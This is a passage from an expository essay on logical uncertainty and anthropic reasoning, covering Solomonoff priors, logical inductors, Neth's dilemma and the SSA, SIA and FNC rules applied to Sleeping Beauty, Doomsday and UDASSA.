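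cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, proposed a way around this, based on an older paper by Abram Demski. Number all the sentences of arithmetic, and let bit N of a sequence stand for the truth of sentence N. Then search through the proofs of Peano arithmetic (PA) in order of length. After a proof of sentence N, update the prior on the fact that bit N is 1, and after a refutation, on the fact that it is 0. The bits can arrive in any order, because one can condition on "the seventh bit is 1" without knowing the first six. The prior receives no information about what the bits mean. The hope was that it would pick up their regularities anyway and become confident of many theorems long before the search reached them.

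The prior can't learn the whole sequence, because no program generates it. This holds even if the program may print either bit for sentences that PA leaves open. Suppose a program F printed a 1 for every sentence PA proves and a 0 for every sentence PA refutes. Then a program G could look up the bit F prints for "G outputs 1" and output the opposite. If the bit is 1, G outputs 0, so PA refutes the sentence and the bit should have been 0. If the bit is 0, G outputs 1, so PA proves the sentence and the bit should have been 1.

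The prior gives these sequences zero probability even as a group. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a proof for a closely related set of sequences, and the same reasoning works here. Suppose the sequences that are right about every theorem and every refuted sentence had a total probability of 10%. At some length, their opening segments have a total probability of at most 12%. There are finitely many such segments, so a program can include a list of them. To find a bit for sentence N, the program approximates the prior from below until it has found at least 8% probability on longer strings that start with one of these segments, then prints the majority value of bit N. If that value were wrong, wrong strings would have at least 4% of the 12%, leaving at most 8% for the right ones, which have 10%. So the majority is always right, and the program prints a sequence that is right about every theorem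 and every refuted sentence, which is impossible for a program.

The joint probability of the theorems therefore goes to zero as one conditions on more and more of them. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities may misbehave as a result. Conditioning a logical inductor for pure logic on PA does not have this problem.

Wei Dai raised a more practical objection in a comment to cousin_it. A short program can search all proofs up to some length, such as 10^100, print the correct bit for each sentence it settles, and toss a coin for the others. Its output will match every bit the prior receives for a very long time. It is hard to think of an equally short program that would do as well and isn't a variant of this one. After many updates, such programs would hold nearly all the weight, and they only toss a coin for sentences beyond their search limit. cousin_it suggested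 a prior that also penalises slow programs. Charlie Steiner replied that rewarding speed alone favours a lookup table of known answers, so the penalty has to balance running time against length.

### What the prior provably picks up

cousin_it's case rested on the claim that the prior learns every computable regularity in the bits, including rules of inference such as "if A and A → B are provable, so is B". Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof. The closest result she knew was by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They showed that the normalised prior detects any computable pattern on part of a sequence even if the rest has no structure at all. If every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, for example, the predictions for even bits become correct in the limit, whatever the odd bits are. The unnormalised prior can fail on very simple patterns of this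 sort.

Kosoy argued that such a theorem covers only the next bit, given all the earlier ones. If a rule makes two bits equal, she knew of no proof that the prior gives them the same probability before either is observed. This case matters most in logic, because two sentences that PA can prove equivalent should have the same credence before anyone knows whether either is true. A logical inductor's prices do come to agree along any efficiently generated sequence of such pairs.

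cousin_it accepted the criticism and retracted the post. The mistake had been to assume that if a hypothesis starts with positive probability and every observation fits it, its probability must rise to 1. His counterexample is a prior divided equally between two hypotheses:

- all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random;
- all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are random.

If every bit is 0, each odd bit halves the weight of "all even bits are 0" relative to its rival, and each even bit restores it. The probability of "all even bits are 0" therefore alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. Just before each even bit, the prior's probability for a 0 is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and it never gets higher, although every even bit so far has been 0. The actual Solomonoff prior predicts this sequence well, since a short program prints nothing but zeros. But the example shows that an argument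 from positive prior probability alone is not enough.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that the 2011 convergence result relies on a proof cited as a private communication, and they could find no public version of it. They prove that for a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the sum of the squared errors on the bits it fixes is finite, but their bound on that sum grows exponentially with k. With k = 100, the bound is more than 10^68 times an unstated constant, compared with about 69 plus a constant when a 100-bit program generates the entire sequence. They don't know whether a much smaller bound is possible. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors is unbounded, although it grows very slowly.

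Their result on classification is more encouraging. Suppose the sequence alternates between questions and answers, and a k-bit program can produce each answer from its question within a fixed time limit. The bound then grows only polynomially with k, however complicated the questions are. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones, which should be easy to learn even though no simple process generates films. One could present arithmetic the same way, with each sentence followed by its truth value. The theorem would then apply to a family of sentences that a program can settle within such a limit, but not to all the theorems of PA.

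### The even bits and the odd bits

The normalised Solomonoff prior learns that all the even bits are 1, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. Scott Garrabrant objected, in his exchange with cousin_it, that this success depends on which hypotheses the prior contains and not on how Bayes' theorem combines them, so adding one more hypothesis can stop the prior from learning this pattern.

Let G be the hypothesis that the even bits are 1 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Let H be a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly, which no computable hypothesis can do. H also predicts that the even bits are 1, except that it assigns 90% probability to 0 on every fourth even bit. Suppose a mixture starts with equal weight on G and H. On each odd bit, H assigns probability 1 to the actual bit and G assigns 1/2, so the odds in favour of H double. After four odd bits they are 16 to 1. The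 mixture then assigns a probability of 16/17 × 0.9, or about 85%, to the next even bit, the fourth, being 0.

The bit is 1. H had given that a probability of only 10%, so its odds fall by a factor of ten, to 1.6 to 1. Four more odd bits raise them to 25.6 to 1, and the mixture makes the same mistake with slightly more confidence. Each cycle multiplies the odds by 16/10, so H's losses on the even bits never cancel its gains on the odd ones. Garrabrant describes the hypothesis as gaining trust on the odd bits and using it up on the even ones.

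cousin_it replied that this is a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, and he gave a recipe that works for any prior P. Choose a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones P considers less likely. Mix P equally with a hypothesis that knows these odd bits and treats the even bits as coin tosses. On every odd bit the added hypothesis at least doubles its odds against P, and on every even bit it loses at most half of them. It therefore has at least two thirds of the weight before each even bit, and the mixture's probability for a 1 never rises above 2/3.

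Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the prior assigns probability 0 to the real world. If the mixture contained a hypothesis T that was right about both the odd and the even bits, T would match H on the odd bits and gain on it by a factor of ten at every fourth even bit, so H's influence would soon disappear. Bayesian learning is reliable when the truth is among the hypotheses, and a weather forecaster may be willing to assume that it is. The assumption fails in arithmetic because no computable hypothesis gets every provable and refutable sentence right.

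Traders avoid the problem because they need not bet on everything. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit, so G, which treated the odd bits as random, lost half its weight on each one. A trader that can predict only the even bits can ignore the odd ones. If it buys "the next even bit is 1" whenever the price is below 0.90, it gains at least 10 cents each time, so by the logical induction criterion such prices cannot keep recurring. Adding traders that can predict the odd bits doesn't change this. They make money only until the prices of the odd bits are about right, and their finite total gains can't cover the losses from wrong prices on the even bits forever.

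*Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) develops this idea outside logic. An incomplete model, such as "every even bit is 1", restricts what may happen without giving a probability to every outcome. The paper associates gamblers with a countable set of such models and proves a convergence theorem for the resulting forecasts. The environment has to conform to one of the models, but an adversary may choose anything that model allows, even in response to the forecasts.

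### A logical inductor contains the prior's predictions

A logical inductor can also predict observations. Add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … to its language, each standing for a sentence that the axioms do not mention. The prover never lists anything that restricts them, so every string of truth values remains plausible. Let P_∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that these truth values begin with the string x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every string x,

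P_∞(x) ≥ C × M(x).

In their terminology, the limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure, which is another name for the Solomonoff prior M.

For each number k, the proof uses a trader with $1 that approximates M from below and buys tickets on any string priced at less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of its approximate weight. Each dollar spent buys tickets with an M-weighted average payout of at least 2(k + 1) dollars. If no constant C worked, every trader would find enough such tickets to bring its average payout to at least k + 1 dollars. Some string must pay at least the average, so each trader would have a possible gain of k dollars for $1 at risk. Combining these traders would give a single trader that exploits the market.

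Under a standard scoring rule, a forecaster that gave probability q to an event that occurs receives a penalty of −log₂ q, which is 1 for a 50% forecast and 0 for a certain one. The inequality implies that the total penalty of the limiting prices is never more than log₂(1/C) above that of the Solomonoff prior. If C were 1/1,024, the difference would be at most 10 over the entire sequence. The limiting prices can therefore learn to predict whatever the Solomonoff prior can, with at most a constant additional penalty in total. The size of C can't be determined directly, and it varies between inductors.

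The reverse inequality fails because the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences that correctly label every theorem and every refuted sentence of PA, while the Solomonoff prior gives that set probability zero. The limiting prices also need no normalisation.

Both sides of the comparison are uncomputable, however. The theorem is about P_∞ and gives no guarantee about how good the prices of the b's are on day 1,000. Conditioning the daily prices on the bits seen so far also might not give another logical inductor, because the theorem that it does assumes that an efficient program could list the facts being added, and this need not be true of real observations.

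### Which machine?

Every universal machine defines its own Solomonoff prior. On the machine in the table, "all zeros" took 3 bits and "four zeros, then ones" took 6. On a machine that swapped the two programs, the probability that the next bit is 1 after the same observation, 0000, would be 8/9. Neth compares this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. The word "grue" applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so all emeralds observed so far are both green and grue. Whether "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which words a language takes as basic.

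The standard reply is that the difference eventually disappears. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it is first given a translation program. If the translation takes 100 bits, each prior is at least about 2^-100 times the other on every string. Once normalised, two such priors give probability zero to the same events. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1 under either prior, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

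This is little help to someone who has seen only a few bits. A factor of 2^-100 can take a lot of evidence to overcome, and whoever chooses the machine can make the translation as long as they like. Neth grants the reply for the sake of argument, because another difficulty remains even in the long run.

### Neth's dilemma

A Solomonoff prior can't be computed, so anyone who wants to use one needs a computable approximation, such as one that stops looking for shorter programs after a fixed time. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One approximation may give positive probability to a sequence that another rules out, in which case the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies.

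Neth gives a deliberately extreme example of two distributions. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and the other is certain that every bit is 0. If every bit so far has been 0, the first gives probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0 and the second gives probability 1, however many bits have been observed. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one distribution gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability 0, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

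The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of machine and is uncomputable. Its defenders reply that priors based on different machines converge, and that the prior can be approximated. Neth argues that they can't give both replies together, because computable approximations need not converge. Defenders could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but all of these would then rule out some computable sequences from the start, which is the kind of assumption the prior was supposed to avoid.

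A defender of the Solomonoff prior might say that an agent's real probabilities are those of the uncomputable prior, and that the approximations are just tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such a prior, since it seems plausible that anything the agent represents or acts on is computable.

### Do logical inductors face the same dilemma?

The order in which the logical induction algorithm lists the traders affects every price, much as the choice of universal machine affects the Solomonoff prior. The limiting prices behave like Solomonoff priors. If a computable random process generates the observations, the limiting prices of any two logical inductors both dominate that process. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, both therefore converge to its true probabilities, and so to each other. But nobody can compute the limiting prices.

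Two logical inductors for the same theory can disagree forever about sentences that describe the first inductor's daily prices, even though those prices are computable. Let S_n be true exactly when the first inductor's price for S_n on day n is below 0.50. That price approaches 0.50 as n grows. The second inductor includes an additional trader that runs the first inductor's computation to determine whether S_n is true before betting on it. This trader is too slow to count as efficient, but the construction works for any trader that a computer can run, so the result is still a logical inductor. Its price for S_n on day n approaches 1 when S_n is true and 0 when it is false. From some day onward, the two inductors' prices for each day's sentence therefore differ by about 50 percentage points.

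The dilemma is less damaging for logical induction, because the logical induction criterion guarantees some agreement among the computable prices. Provability induction, for example, holds for any ordering of the traders. An arbitrary computable approximation to the Solomonoff prior has no comparable guarantee. Under both theories, a credence needed today still depends on the arbitrary choices.

| | Solomonoff prior | Computable approximation to it | Logical inductor |
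|---|---|---|---|
| Object priced | Strings of observed bits | Strings of observed bits | Sentences, including sentences about observed bits |
| Computability | Uncomputable, though a program can approach M(x) from below | Computable | Daily prices are computable, limiting prices are not |
| Meaning at a finite time | A definite probability (once normalised) that nobody can calculate | A coherent probability one can use | A price one can use, which may be incoherent or far from its limit |
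| Arbitrary choices | Universal machine, coding of observations, method of normalising | The same, plus the method of approximation | Order and weights of traders, order of proofs, choice among suitable prices |
| Guarantees | Learns every computable sequence; any two versions almost surely converge | Fails on some computable sequence; two versions may disagree forever | Learns efficiently generated patterns of theorems; limiting prices dominate the Solomonoff prior |

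## How do the anthropic rules work, and do they need a Solomonoff prior?

Anthropic arguments use the fact that an observation is one's own. The standard anthropic rules start with a prior probability for each possible world and adjust it by counting observers. None of them needs the Solomonoff prior, because the counting works the same way wherever the prior comes from.

### Worlds and the positions in them

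Lewis's centred worlds are worlds with one observer at one time marked as the centre. To set credences over them, we assign each world a probability and divide that probability among the centres in it that fit our evidence.

For each world w, let P(w) be its prior probability and n(w) the number of observers in it whose evidence is exactly the same as one's own. Let N(w) be the number of observers in the reference class, the group from which one imagines oneself drawn, such as all humans. The three main rules give w the following weights:

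- self-sampling assumption (SSA): P(w) × n(w) / N(w)
- self-indication assumption (SIA): P(w) × n(w)
- full non-indexical conditioning (FNC): P(w) × the probability that w contains at least one observer with exactly one's own memories

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities.

Bostrom (2000) proposed SSA in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*. In SSA, the fraction n(w)/N(w) is the chance that a random draw from the reference class picks someone with one's own evidence. SIA adds that one's existence is evidence for worlds with many observers, so it first multiplies the prior by N(w). Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that N(w) then cancels, so the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class includes everyone who could have one's evidence. Neal calls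 the combined rule "SSA+SIA", but other authors usually call it SIA.

FNC, Neal's own proposal, conditions on the fact that somebody has your memories, in every detail, but not on the fact that this person is you. Suppose an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9%. FNC also uses the fact that this subject has your age, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance ε that a given subject matches all of this is tiny, so the chance that at least one of n subjects does is almost exactly n × ε. The probability of 20 subjects is then 20/210, or 9.5%, which is also what SIA gives.

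The two rules give different answers only when duplicates become likely. If N independent observers each have probability ε of having your memories, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This chance levels off near 1, whereas SIA's count has no limit. Neal estimates that there are about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of human memories. Even on generous assumptions about life elsewhere, the observable universe would contain only about 10^42 observers in its whole history.

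### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she knows the plan but can't tell which day it is. The philosopher Adam Elga, who introduced the problem to the literature in 2000, asked what credence she should then give to heads.

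There are three centred worlds: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday. Each waking counts as one observer.

| Rule | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Heads, on waking | Heads, once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of Beauty's wakings only | 1/2 × 1/1 | 1/2 × 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, class with 1,000 other people's wakings added | 1/2 × 1/1,001 | 1/2 × 2/1,002 | about 1/3 | about 1/2 |
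| SIA | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| FNC, wakings that differ in small details | 1/2 × ε | 1/2 × (2ε − ε²) | about 1/3 | 1/2 |
| FNC, wakings certain to be exactly alike | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

David Lewis defended the answer of 1/2. On Sunday Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2, and she knew she would wake whatever happened, so she seems to learn nothing new by waking. The awkward consequence is that once she knows it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 2/3, as the first row shows. Neal finds this ridiculous, because she is then in the same position as anyone who has slept well and has to guess the result of a fair coin toss.

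Neal supports 1/3 by giving Beauty a companion, the Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days regardless of the coin. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he reasons that this had probability 1/2 under heads and 1 under tails, so heads now has probability 1/3. Beauty has the same information, so it would be odd for her to accept his reasoning and still answer 1/2. If both use SSA with a reference class that contains his wakings and hers, they agree on 2/5, which is neither 1/3 nor 1/2.

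Another of Neal's examples involves no memory loss. A sailor visits two ports, and in each of them a woman wants to have his child. He tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each woman, and on heads only with the one whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and don't know the order of the cities. Your mother would have had a child with probability 1/2 under heads and 1 under tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you then find that your mother's city is listed first, the probability of heads returns to 1/2, just as Beauty's does when she hears that it is Monday.

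In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) argues for 1/3 in a way meant to leave defenders of 1/2 no step to reject. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the researchers may wake her, and remembers the plan while dreaming. In the dream, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, heads and tails are equally likely, and the day is independent of the coin, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Waking up rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday. The other three remain equally likely, and only one of them includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

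Someone who still answers 1/2 must object to the credences in the dream or to the way Beauty updates them. A common objection to the update is that "today is Monday" expresses a different claim at each moment, so Beauty can't use her earlier credences to condition on it. Ackermans replies that "today" refers to the same day in the morning as in the afternoon. The last step of the argument is that the ordinary Beauty, who has no dream, should answer as the dreaming one does.

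The argument needs a principle of indifference between the two days, because the result depends on the credence Beauty gives each day in the dream. If she gave Monday a credence of m, still independently of the coin, her credence in heads on waking would be m/(1 + m). That is 1/3 when m is 1/2, but about 0.47 when m is 0.9.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates. The universe is finite under both, with 10^24 observers under T1 and 10^36 under T2. The evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, T2 is already about a trillion times more likely.

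Suppose that the same fraction s of observers is in the philosopher's situation under both theories. The odds of T2 to T1 are then

SIA: (1/2 × s × 10^36) / (1/2 × s × 10^24) = 10^12, or a trillion to one.

SSA: (1/2 × s) / (1/2 × s) = 1, or even odds.

FNC agrees with SIA here, because 10^36 observers are far too few to make a duplicate likely.

The experiment would hardly help. Neal supposes that almost any scientific result has at least a one in a billion chance of being wrong, through faulty equipment, incompetence or fraud. A result against T2 with that reliability would reduce the odds by a factor of a billion, but they would still be 1,000 to 1 in favour of T2.

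### What the rules need as inputs

The prior P(w) appears as a separate factor in all three formulas, and nothing else in them depends on where it came from. To compare two theories, a person has to supply

- the prior odds between them;
- for SIA, how many observers are in one's own situation under each theory, or at least the ratio of the two numbers;
- for SSA, a reference class and the number of its members as well;
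- for FNC, the probability under each theory that somebody with one's exact memories exists.

The one restriction on the prior is that the weights must have a finite sum after SIA multiplies them. If the probability of a world with n observers is proportional to 1/n², SIA multiplies it by up to n. The resulting weights can be as large as 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which add up to infinity and so can't be turned into probabilities. Bostrom avoids this by giving probability zero to worlds with more than some finite number of observers. Even with the 1/n² prior, SIA gives definite odds between any two worlds.

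In practice, authors take their priors from ordinary evidence. Bostrom writes that a prior for how long humanity will last can legitimately come only from assessing actual dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction within 200 years at about 5% before any anthropic adjustment. Neal likewise starts from scientific plausibility. He counts being unable to work out what a theory implies as a normal source of uncertainty, and says readers can replace the coin in his examples with an unknown digit of pi.

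In one of Neal's examples, the prior odds come from doubt about a calculation. An astronomer has used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy contains about 1,000 earth-like planets. She puts the odds at 10 to 1 that Einstein's theory would give much the same number, but when she repeats the calculation with it, she gets a billion. Such calculations go wrong about 10% of the time, so a divergent result had a probability of about 0.1 if Newton's theory was adequate and nearly 1 if it wasn't. This brings the odds to 1 to 1. They depend only on her guess about the theories and a rough error rate. Before she had checked her work, SIA and FNC would then multiply the odds in favour of the billion planets by a million.

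Ordinary evidence cannot settle some cosmological questions. Suppose space is shaped like a torus in one theory and like a sphere with a trillion times less volume in another. Neal sees no basis for any prior odds between them, and equal odds are as arbitrary as any others. Prior odds are easier to justify when two theories share the same physical laws and differ only in how they approximate the consequences. Such theories are competing estimates of a mathematical result that nobody can compute exactly, and people have experience of how reliable approximations are.

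The Solomonoff prior would at least supply a number for the torus and the sphere, since it favours whichever theory takes fewer bits to write down. When applied to a single observer's experiences, it also divides probability among centres. A program can print those experiences by describing a world and then locating the observer in it. If the two parts take 200 and 50 bits, the program has weight 2^-250. An observer in the same world who takes 10 more bits to locate gets 1/1,024 of that weight, whereas SIA counts the two observers equally. This method's answers to Sleeping Beauty and the Presumptuous Philosopher depend on the lengths of those descriptions. A person can also use description length for the worlds alone and combine the resulting odds with SSA, SIA or FNC.

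### Choosing between the rules

The case for SIA is that it gives the one-third answer and does not depend on a reference class. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is a better rule than SSA and that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. One reason to accept it is that it follows from the same reasoning as the one-third answer, with larger numbers. If the researchers woke Beauty a trillion times after tails, that reasoning would give odds of a trillion to one in favor of tails. Someone who accepts 1/3 but finds the philosopher absurd has to explain at what number of wakings the reasoning fails.

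Bostrom's deeper objection is that only actual observers think of themselves as samples, so we should not regard ourselves as drawn from all the observers who might have existed. Our existence is then evidence only against theories on which there would probably be no observers. In the sailor's case, though, the child plainly might not have been born, and the child's existence does count as evidence. It is much less clear whether anything similar is true of a whole universe.

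Neal defends the philosopher's reasoning when the theories disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of fixed size. His example is a theory published by L. S. Marochnik in 1983, which says that earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains a tenth of the stars and the rival theory allows planets everywhere. SIA puts the odds at 10 to 1 against Marochnik. If astronomers then find that the sun lies in the zone, the odds return to 1 to 1. Under SSA, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same finding moves them to 10 to 1 in favour of Marochnik.

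To judge between these answers, Neal imagines a few beings living inside every star, including the sun. When they discover humans on a nearby planet, they treat this as 10 to 1 evidence against Marochnik's theory, because most stars would have no such planet if he were right. Once they learn that the sun is in the zone, the discovery no longer counts against him. Similarly, finding a fish in an acidic lake doesn't show that its species lives only in acidic lakes. The star-beings agree with SIA at every step, provided they don't start out favouring Marochnik's theory because it makes planet-dwellers rare and star-beings like themselves more typical.

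Bostrom's story concerns the size of the universe, and Neal admits that his companions don't help with it. He argues instead that nobody has well-founded prior odds on such theories, so the example can't refute SIA or FNC. This weakens the objection but doesn't show that the trillion-to-one odds are reasonable. SIA also still favours an infinite universe infinitely over any finite one. Neal has a better answer for the planet calculation. If intelligent species were very common, one of them would probably have reached Earth and changed its history, so the lack of contact limits how many there can be.

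SSA is attractive because it leaves the physicists at even odds and explains how anyone can learn from measurements in a very large universe. In such a universe, every possible wrong reading will occur for some observer, so the fact that somebody got a certain reading is no evidence that it is right. But if only one observer in a billion is misled, then under SSA one's own reading favours the truth over the error by about a billion to one. SIA and FNC also let observers learn from measurements, as long as the universe isn't too large.

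The main objection to SSA is the Doomsday Argument. Suppose you are the 60 billionth human and the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 10^11 or, if humanity colonises the galaxy, 10^14. One human has your birth rank in either case, so n(w) is 1 and SSA's weights are 1/10^11 and 1/10^14. Under SSA, the chance of colonisation therefore falls from 50% to about 0.1%. SIA's weights are equal, so the chance stays at 50%.

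SSA's figure also depends on who counts as a member of the reference class. Neal asks whether it includes extinct relatives of *Homo sapiens*, or descendants with computers in their brains. According to Neal, Bostrom replies that choosing a class is like choosing a prior, which Bayesians do all the time. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who matters. Neal seems right, and relying on such a choice is a serious weakness in a rule for factual questions. Bostrom would still rather accept the Doomsday conclusion than SIA, though he builds a modified version of SSA meant to avoid both.

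FNC has the simplest justification, since it is ordinary conditioning on everything you remember. It also gives a more sensible answer than SSA on whether bacteria are intelligent. Earth has about 10^21 bacteria for every human, so if bacteria were intelligent, almost all observers would be bacteria. SSA with a reference class of all intelligent beings therefore cuts the odds that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of 10^21. FNC leaves those odds unchanged, because the intelligence of bacteria doesn't affect whether a person with your memories exists.

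FNC has a problem when the universe is so large that every set of memories occurs somewhere. The probability that someone has your memories is then close to 1 under every theory, so no observation can favour one theory over another. Neal sets such universes aside, arguing that people reason badly about extreme assumptions. This restricts FNC considerably, because by his own account most cosmological theories of the time favoured an infinite universe.

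### Is there a right way to divide credence among centres?

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no rule for dividing credence between centres in the same world is rationally compelling. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is faces what Adlam calls superficial self-location. In any one world that person woke at only one time that morning, so each possible time belongs to a different world, and facts about sleep make some times more likely than others. In pure self-location, all the possible centres are in one world and feel the same from the inside. Elga's example is Dr Evil, who learns that an exact duplicate of him now exists and wonders whether he is the duplicate.

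The usual answer is that Dr Evil should give each possibility a credence of 1/2, by a principle of indifference. Adlam compares this with dropping a needle on a wooden floor and asking whether it will cross a crack. Treating all angles of the needle as equally likely gives a different probability from treating all vertical distances between its two ends as equally likely. We can choose between these assumptions by looking at how the needle is dropped, but no comparable physical process places Dr Evil in one body or the other.

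There is therefore more than one way to divide the probability. Suppose someone makes five copies of a person, with masses in the ratio 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy should give probability 1/5 to being the heaviest if the probability is divided equally among the copies, but 10/18, or about 56%, if it is divided in proportion to mass. Adlam sees nothing that makes the equal division compulsory, and also argues that bets can't show which division is right, because they only reveal which copies the bettor cares about.

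This is hard to accept in extreme cases. If 999 of your 1,000 exact duplicates are flesh and blood and one is a simulation, it seems unreasonable to be nearly sure that you are the simulation. Adlam's view permits this and traces the intuition against it to everyday cases in which some process did determine the outcome. That explains the intuition, but many people will trust it more than the argument.

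If Adlam is right, evidence can still constrain the probabilities of whole worlds, but any argument that needs a particular division of probability within a world would fail. Even if most beings with your experiences are simulations, you would not have to believe that you are one. The Doomsday Argument would also fail, and Ackermans's argument would lose its premise that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. Adlam suggests that Beauty should answer 1/2 both before and after she hears that it is Monday.

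FNC appears to be consistent with Adlam's thesis, because it never divides credence among centres. It depends only on whether a world contains someone with certain memories, which is a fact about the world. When Beauty's wakings are certain to be exactly alike, FNC even gives the pair of answers that Adlam favours. If a fly crawls up the wall on one day and down it on the other, the wakings feel different, so the uncertainty is no longer purely self-locating and FNC's answer of about 1/3 doesn't conflict with the thesis.

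### Do observers need rules of their own?

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects that the rules have nothing to do with observers. In Leslie's example, three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 people receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know the century, SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that it is the later one. If we replace the people with green balls, three in one group and 5,000 in another, the same reasoning gives the same probability that a ball of unknown origin came from the larger group. The difficulty in both cases is that nobody has specified how the person or ball was selected.

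Statisticians have studied such problems for decades as length-biased sampling. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes, equally often. Someone who arrives at a random moment is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as a short one. The average wait is 8 minutes in a long gap and 4 in a short one, so the overall average is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 4, or about 6.7 minutes. This is longer than 6 minutes, which is half the average gap. SIA weights worlds by their number of observers just as this calculation weights gaps by their length.

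Whether that weighting is correct depends on the set-up. If a forest contains one pack of 5 wolves and another of 10, a wolf seen at random has a 2/3 probability of coming from the larger pack. But if the forest has only one pack, equally likely to have 5 wolves or 10, and you are certain to be shown a wolf either way, seeing one doesn't change the odds. Burock treats the Presumptuous Philosopher like the second case, because only one of the two universes exists, and concludes that the physicists should stay at even odds.

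On this view, anthropic arguments are ordinary sampling problems, and we can trust them only when we know the selection process. The sailor's child could still answer 1/3, because the story explains how the sailor chose the mothers. But in the wolf example you are guaranteed, by stipulation, to see a wolf whatever the size of the pack, and a defender of SIA denies that you were guaranteed to exist in the smaller universe. Burock's comparison therefore depends on an assumption that defenders of SIA reject, and sampling theory alone can't establish whether it is true.

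## What does the Solomonoff prior say about which observer one is?

The anthropic rules combine a prior over worlds with a count of observers, whereas the Solomonoff prior can weight worlds and observers together. The best-known proposal for doing this is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is another name for the Solomonoff prior. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had abandoned it for a theory about choices.

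### A world and a way to find someone

In *Summary of UDASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney describes observer-moments as stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, people should think of their present moment as a random draw from all such moments. UDASSA gives a moment more weight in this draw if short programs print it.

Finney suspects that most of the weight of a human observer-moment comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. Christiano's version assigns probabilities directly only to experiences, but one can still add up the weights of all the programs that generate a given universe.

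Suppose four observers have exactly your experiences, one in world A and three in world B.

| Observer | Bits for the world | Bits to find the observer | Total | Weight, in units of 2^-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in A | 200 | 50 | 250 | 64 |
| First in B | 202 | 50 | 252 | 16 |
| Second in B | 202 | 51 | 253 | 8 |
| Third in B | 202 | 54 | 256 | 1 |

The weights add up to 89, so you are in world B with probability 25/89, or 28%. If you are in B, you are the first of its three observers with probability 16/25, or 64%. With the same prior odds of 4 to 1 between the worlds, the three observers in B would count equally under SIA, and B would have a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Under SSA, with a reference class of people who have your experiences, B would keep its prior probability of 20%.

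A rough calculation shows why a two-part program could be the shortest. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a program can specify one cubic metre at one second with about 330 bits. By Neal's estimate of the number of possible human memories, listing one person's memories directly would take about 100 billion bits. This comparison somewhat understates the length of the two-part program. If chance events shaped the memories, the program also has to specify how each event turned out, though a direct list would have to include that information too. It is only a conjecture that the shortest program divides into a world and a finder, since some program might save bits by using the same ones for both.

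### What are a trillion copies worth?

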